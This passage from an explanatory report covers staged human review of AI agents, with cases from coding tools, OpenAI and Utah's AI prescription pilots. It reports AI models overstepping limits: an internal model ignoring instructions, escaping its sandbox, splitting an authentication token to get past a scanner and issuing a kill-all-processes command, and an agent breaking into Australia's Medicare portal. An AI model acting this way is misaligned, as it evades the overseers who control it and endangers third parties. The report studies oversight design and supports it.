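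Out of habit, users also tend to permit more than they have seen the agent do. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete a folder as well as tidy a spreadsheet, so a user who has watched twenty harmless scripts run may give the agent permission to do almost anything the user's own account can do.

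People can bypass the prompts without first setting an error limit or deciding which changes will bring the prompts back. A rule in a settings file stays there when the model changes, unless someone removes it.

Informal trust has some value because a developer who has used an agent for months has seen whether its programs work, which a log of approvals may not show. Developers can also test code before release and restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The shop's employees get even less feedback, since few customers complain when they are overpaid.

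Anthropic cites the behaviour of experienced users to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The low detection rate among its testers supports this criticism of permanent pre-approval, but it doesn't count against a short review period in which checking is the reviewer's main task and planted errors are used to measure how well they do it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often.

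An organisation that wants to give agents more authority based on a reviewed record has to prevent individual users from doing so out of habit. In Claude Code, administrators can set the default mode for everyone and turn off auto mode. The shop would similarly keep the control that ends refund review off the reviewer's screen.

### More work for the same reviewers

A review period also needs people with time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year.

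| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. Because the number of active developers also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

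The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment, but if the company had used these approvals to decide whether to promote an agent, the agreement rate could have risen simply because reviewers were busier.

Code quality at the company didn't obviously drop. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who used AI didn't spend disproportionate time on fixes afterwards. He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how hard the code will be to maintain. Their study is good evidence that human review became thinner, but it doesn't show that this did harm.

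Other records show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed pull requests made with AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Because both rates fell, whether AI helped write a particular change can't fully explain the decline. Reviewers may also have been overloaded, which would lead them to comment less on all changes.

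*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas GitHub's approach is to give first-time contributors more scrutiny.

The evidence is mixed on how AI affects the time and attention each change gets. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, and that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people's did. It suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first review to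 a decision and received slightly more comments.

The shop should therefore limit the agent's speed during the review period. If the agent went from 100 refunds a day to 209 and the same employees had to check them all in the same hours, they would have less than half as much time for each refund. The shop could cap the agent at 100 a day until the review ended, or hire another reviewer.

### OpenAI's pause and partial restart

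OpenAI did something close to reducing a model's authority and then cautiously expanding it again. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model in a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The competition's instructions were to post on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen the method, and several record-setting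 entries later used it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked a request that contained an authentication token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

A reviewer who checked these steps one at a time might have approved all of them. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session and alert the user. It also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect.

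Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart.

This was a sensible order of events, and limited use made the problems easier to contain. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of incidents, replayed situations or hours of use since the restart, so an outsider can't calculate how strong the new record is. The low-severity label also deserves some caution, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but it might succeed next time.

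When an agent's tasks are long, an organisation should count reviewed tasks instead of actions, and a reviewer should judge each task as a whole. If an agent takes 25 actions per task, 250 approved actions cover only ten tasks. Even if a perfect reviewer found nothing wrong with any of those actions, the agent's true failure rate could still be 25% per task.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

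Another OpenAI agent went well beyond its task in June 2026, and the company didn't document the incident until August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

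The agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
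| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, so the evidence had been in its records for weeks before anyone recognised it. An organisation can find an incident in a complete log only if a person or a program examines the right part of it.

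After the internal record, OpenAI took another four weeks to send the email, which went to a public inbox for security tips. Agency staff didn't see it for a day and a half. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long". The government's own systems had missed the intrusion too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

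A delay of 54 days would be expensive for the shop. Its agent would issue about 3,900 refunds in that time, while its 50-refund review pays for itself if monitoring would take more than 84 refunds to detect a bad agent. But one unusual breach can't show how long ordinary errors go unnoticed, because newspapers rarely report incidents that companies catch within minutes and can't report those that nobody catches.

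### Actions that nobody granted

A review period would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, because it would have covered only the authority the agent had been granted, and nobody had authorized it to break into a server. If OpenAI had checked the agent's first 250 reports on medical spending and found every figure correct, it would have had good evidence that the agent wrote accurate reports, but almost none about whether the agent would break into a server when it couldn't find a number.

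Protection against such actions has to come from the permission system, the software that allows or blocks each request. This is fairly easy for refunds because the payment software already enforces the shop's limits.

Setting limits in software is much harder for an agent that browses the web. A list of approved sites would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the agent attacked a statistics portal through its public page, and such a portal is an obvious place to research medical spending. The software would also have had to restrict what the agent could send to each site, which might have blocked some legitimate searches. An organisation may find research agents less useful under such tight limits.

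The software can also fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did after an hour of attempts by an agent. An organisation can treat such attempts as a warning. Claude Code, for example, brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row.

The shop should therefore have its reviewer read refused requests as well as completed refunds. If the agent requests a $140 refund, is refused, and then issues two $70 refunds on the same order, both are within the limit, and only the refused request makes their purpose clear. Before the review period begins, an employee could also try to get a $101 refund through every tool the agent can reach, including the one that issues store credit.

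## The Utah prescription pilots

Before an AI system renewed its first prescription in Utah, the state set how many of the system's decisions a physician would review. Utah has since approved four more health pilots with staged review. It publishes the agreements, so outsiders can compare the planned review with what happened.

### Temporary relief from licensing rules

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians authorise prescriptions. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign off, and in medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing.

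The first prescription agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a network of physicians who see patients by video. The parties signed the 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the published text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions. It made a similar promise to the physicians whose names appear on the renewals, as long as that is their only role and they have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

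Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The authority itself is narrow. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, which covers conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal goes through these steps:

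1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer one with a different dose.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

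### Doctronic's three phases

| Phase | Cases | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | A physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | The renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the first two phases, physicians judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and how well it reasoned.

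As with refunds, finding no errors would put the upper limit on the AI's error rate at 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after 1,250, if physicians missed nothing. Phase three can detect a large deterioration but not a small one. If Doctronic handles 400 renewals a month and 2% are wrong, a physician who reads 20 of them, the 5% minimum, has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors that month.

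The agreement's benchmarks for leaving phase one are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. It sets no number for any of them. So nobody had committed in public to a rate of physician agreement below which the AI would stay in phase one, and the office could decide whether a result was good enough after seeing it.

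The first benchmark could also have given Doctronic a reason to escalate fewer doubtful cases to physicians, if the office had demanded a high approval rate. The office now says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

The phase descriptions don't include any event that would automatically return the AI from phase two to phase one. The office can prescribe further safeguards, ask for a plan to fix a problem, or end the agreement. It could use these powers to restore full review, but it would have to decide to do so.

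The 12-month term also leaves little time for the phases. It began in October 2025, but patients could not use the system until December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement provides for a yearly review of the system's performance in phase three, which could hardly take place before the term ended.

### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions of each kind

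Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement called for 250 patients in total. The office has since changed the rule. According to its FAQ, the pilot previously would have advanced after 250 prescriptions overall, but now each medication group advances separately after 250 of its own. The office must still approve each move. The FAQ doesn't give a date for the change, so the January report may have described a plan that the parties had not yet written into the contract.

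The new rule is much stricter. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, mental health drugs and blood thinners. If the medication groups match those classes, they need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total, nine times the earlier number. A common class such as cardiovascular drugs could reach its 250 fairly soon, while a rare one stayed under full review. This is sensible because a good overall average can hide poor results in one class.

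The problem remains within each class. The original cardiovascular list ran from common statins, which lower cholesterol, to flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Flecainide could easily have appeared only once or twice in 250 cardiovascular renewals, so the class could have advanced with almost no evidence about that drug. The office has removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. Removing a rare, risky drug is more practical than waiting for 250 cases of it.

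Counting prescriptions instead of patients makes each one weaker evidence, because a patient's prescriptions can share the same error. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the omission affects the decision on every drug. In the extreme case where 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients and each patient's prescriptions were either all right or all wrong, the upper limit on the error rate after a review that found no errors would be 3.0% rather than 1.2%.

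Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the programme, reports that the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The office's list of contract changes includes only the new transition rule and the two drugs, so the article may have confused phases two and three. A 10% sample of 1,000 patients would give 100 reviews. If those reviews found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3.0%, compared with 0.3% if physicians reviewed all 1,000 and found none.

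### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase one. Expressed as 1,000 requests, the percentages come to roughly this:

| What happened | Reported share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| The first or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
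| The AI referred the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| The physician agreed with the referral | 69% of referrals | 193 |
| The physician found the referral too cautious | 31% of referrals | 87 |

The number of requests is unclear because Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no count. Phase one was originally set to end at 250 requests, which suggests about that many or fewer, but Doctronic could have passed 250 while it waited for approval or after the rule changed. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around the first physicians' 91% would be about 86% to 95%.

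Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Agreement on renewals was clearly lower, so the earlier figure was a poor guide to the new task. This doesn't show that the AI got worse, because the tasks and measures differ.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* attributes the whole 9% disagreement to the first physicians asking for more information, such as a laboratory result. These disagreements were not necessarily over errors that would have hurt anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic had rated its disagreements on a published risk scale and placed none above "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported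 a serious safety incident to the office by then.

That safety record can't show how the AI would perform alone, because a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The office wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It also disclosed that outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, although it judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

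### Company physicians and second opinions

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been conscientious, but their employer had a financial interest in ending phase one. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and a few minutes of a physician's time probably cost more. In the shop, a similar conflict of interest was a reason to have the finance manager sign any promotion.

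Doctronic's use of second opinions also favours the AI. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had not accepted it, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate from 91% but never lower it. The first physician accepted 655 renewals in every 1,000 requests, and nobody checked those again. If 3% of them were mistakes, there would be about 20 more bad renewals in addition to the 22 that both physicians questioned, almost doubling the total.

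A rule that required both physicians to approve would give a lower figure for the same AI. Suppose the second physician had read every recommended renewal and also questioned 9% of them, with 3% questioned by both. At least one physician would then have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, so both would have approved 85%. The agreement rate would therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether the organisation counts renewals approved by both physicians, by the first physician, or by at least one of them.

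Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a recent hospital stay, the physician and the AI could agree on a wrong answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, later listed improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot. This could lower the agreement rate at first, because physicians would have more facts to disagree about, even though patients would be safer.

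### Too much caution

The referrals that physicians found too cautious are the less worrying kind of disagreement. They take up a physician's time and make a patient wait, but a person still decides. The office said that too much caution is welcome in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the additional approvals would be cases that were difficult for the AI. If it approved half of the 280 referred cases and chose them no better than at random, physicians would object to about 97 of those 140 renewals, in addition to the 65 they already questioned. Their agreement with its renewals would fall from 91% to 81%.

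A better adjustment would remove only the unnecessary referrals. Only new cases could show whether Doctronic had managed that, because the 91% figure applies to the cautious version. The office would have good reason to restart the count of 250 after such a change.

### The later pilots

Legion Health, the second company to receive an agreement, renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. Its AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce sets a required agreement rate for each phase of Legion's pilot, a requirement that Doctronic's agreement lacked.

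On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and choosing a new treatment without a clinician writing the prescription. It may choose from only eight creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and severe cases. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the third, Expect Fitness, whose AI assigns diagnosis codes for pelvic-floor problems and drafts exercise plans.

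| Pilot | What the AI may do | Stages of review | Condition for lighter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 patients before release; 1,000 after the fact; then 5–10% monthly | Benchmarks without numbers |
| Doctronic, as changed | The same, minus two drugs | 250 prescriptions in each medication group before release | Performance against the benchmarks, and the office's approval |
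| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | 250 requests before release; 1,000 after the fact; then a random monthly sample | Agreement over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild to moderate acne | 100 patients before release; 400 reviewed weekly after the fact; then at least 10% monthly | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed safety stops |
| August AI | Renew maintenance drugs for stable adults | Before release, then after the fact in later phases | Written approval from regulators |
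| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans | Physical therapists review plans in the first phase | Written approval from regulators |

The patient numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), which mentions one reviewing physician. The office's FAQ, however, requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. The office also expects a pilot of this type to complete "hundreds of cases" before applying to move to the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with 100 patients unless many of them return.

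Nolla's pilot has an explicit rule for demotion. A severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure returns the whole system to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. The rule depends on someone noticing the event, which is easier for a data breach than for a side effect that develops slowly.

Nolla's review can reasonably be smaller than Legion's. The side effects of acne creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling, while a badly judged antidepressant renewal could leave a suicidal patient without the help they need. But Nolla's AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment, which is harder than continuing what a physician began. The smaller review makes sense only as long as Nolla's list stays limited to mild drugs.

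### What the thresholds can show

"Over 98%" of 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and "over 99%" of 1,000 allows at most nine. At least 95% agreement on 100 decisions allows five. The chance of passing depends on how often physicians would dispute the AI's decisions in the long run:

| True rate of disputed decisions | Passes Legion's first 250 | Passes Legion's next 1,000 | Passes 95% on 100 decisions |
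|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% | over 99% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% | 98% |
| 5% | under 1% | almost never | 62% |
| 9% | almost never | almost never | 10% |

Legion's first stage is good at stopping an AI with a 5% rate of disputed decisions. Its second stage is so strict that an AI with a 1% rate fails more than half the time. The 95% standard is far less strict, and an AI exactly at the limit passes about 60% of the time.

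If Legion's AI passes the first stage with four disagreements, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of disputed decisions is 3.6%. If it passes the second stage with nine disagreements, the limit is about 1.6%. For Nolla, five disagreements in 100 are consistent with a true rate as high as 10%. The limits on the actual error rate are higher if physicians overlook some errors.

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would mean 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 renewals, far more than the four that Legion's first test allows. The 97% rate, which counts agreement with either of two physicians, would also fail, with seven or eight. Under a 95% standard, the outcome would depend on how agreement is counted, since the 97% rate would pass but the 91% rate would not. Requiring both physicians to approve would probably lower the rate below 91%.

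Doctronic's AI isn't necessarily worse than Legion's. Its drug list is much broader, and a physician who wants another blood test before renewing a heart drug may not want one before renewing a stable patient's antidepressant. Legion's threshold is also a requirement, and the fact sheet doesn't give Legion's actual agreement rate.

Physicians may disagree with each other too often for 98% to be a reasonable requirement. The state's slides report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, even an AI that always made the best possible decision would fall short of 98% when one physician judged it. An AI could then reach 98% only if its cases were easier than Doctronic's or its reviewers had begun to accept whatever it proposed.

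A strict threshold also puts pressure on the reviewers if the company employs them. After four disagreements, a fifth means Legion fails the review of those 250 requests. A physician who is unsure about a renewal would know that asking for a blood test could delay the company's product by months.

To reduce both problems, the office could first measure how often physicians agree with each other on the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, then take that figure into account when setting the threshold. It could also count serious errors separately from requests for more information, because one renewal that ignored a dangerous drug interaction should matter more than five requests for a recent blood test.

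Nolla's rule about missed safety stops is similar, since it counts one kind of serious error separately and tolerates none. But 100 patients can't provide much evidence of how often the AI misses a stop. If ten of them meet a condition that should stop the AI, and it stops for all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Physicians may also be unable to recognise a missed stop when a patient has not disclosed a pregnancy. Test patients with planted conditions would provide more evidence than waiting for real cases.

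### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signers had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live, and they objected to treating renewals as an administrative task. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

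The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The AI also had to ask patients about side effects and whether the drug was still working, and patients still had to see a physician regularly. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

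This was a good argument against immediate suspension, since a physician still had to approve every renewal in phase one. It was a weaker answer to the board's main concern, which applies most strongly to phases two and three. The state promised that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but didn't specify what figure would count as consistent.

In a letter the following month, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that in such pilots, humans review an initial set of cases and then review only intermittently. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

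Continuous review would avoid this objection but give up most of the saving in physicians' time that the pilot is meant to test. The board's stronger argument is about delayed harm. A physician who checks today's renewal can't see a problem that develops over the next year, so 250 agreements are weak evidence about whether patients stay on the wrong drug for too long. To find out, somebody would have to follow the patients and compare them with similar people whose own clinicians renewed their prescriptions.

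The dispute changed how Utah reviews pilots. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. That gives Nolla's review some of the independence that Doctronic's lacked.

### Changes to the tool and independent evaluation

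Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raised a different concern, which she calls scope creep, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she argues that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the supplier may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original version received.

Doctronic's agreement leaves room for the AI to change during the review. The company may use the AI only for the tasks in its proposal, and the office must approve amendments in writing, so Doctronic can't openly expand those tasks without approval. But under the proposal, Doctronic will also regularly update the clinical guidelines and safety settings, and use patients' outcomes to train the AI further. The three phases are based on the number of patients, with no provision for starting again when the model changes. The AI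 might therefore have changed since the first cases by the time Doctronic completed 250.

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left out all injectables for safety but would like to add some, including diabetes drugs, after the system has proved safe. Separate counts for each medication group would give some protection, provided the office treated injectables as a new group and did not add them to one that had already advanced.

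Mello also considers it unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. She says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it to them. The office responds that a physician's name is on every prescription and that companies must insure themselves against harm caused by the AI. Yet Doctronic's agreement also protects that physician from state discipline for relying on the AI, which removes one of the usual reasons to check its work closely.

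The state has begun an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot. Its slides for the board mention third-party validation of the company's reported data, and Fierce Healthcare also reports that a review is under way. That validation could be limited to confirming the 91% figure. A more useful evaluation would give outside physicians a random sample of cases, including renewals that Doctronic's physicians accepted, without showing them the AI's decision or the first physician's verdict. If they found no errors in 300 accepted renewals, the error rate among all renewals Doctronic's physicians accept would probably be below 1%.

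The office plans to use outside evaluators from the start of later pilots. Third parties will check new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that such evaluators will also help oversee the expanded programme. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals, so the supply of qualified reviewers may become a limit.

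### Whether any pilot has moved on

Seven months into the programme, Doctronic was still in phase one. By early November 2026, there was no public sign that it or any other Utah pilot had left its first phase. The after-the-fact review and monthly sampling therefore remain plans, and nobody yet knows whether agreement would hold once physicians stopped approving renewals in advance.

It is also unclear whether Doctronic's agreement is still in force. Its 12-month term ended on about 24 October 2026. Doctronic had to request any extension at least 30 days before then, and the office had to decide before the term ended. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's FAQ mentions up to two. Renewal is not automatic, according to the FAQ, and neither the state nor the company appears to have announced a decision.

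If the office refused an extension or Doctronic never requested one, the relief has ended and the ordinary licensing rules apply again. If the office granted the extension, Doctronic has until about October 2027 to complete 250 prescriptions in each medication group. Groups of common drugs may reach that number easily, but some of the smaller groups could remain in phase one for the whole second year.
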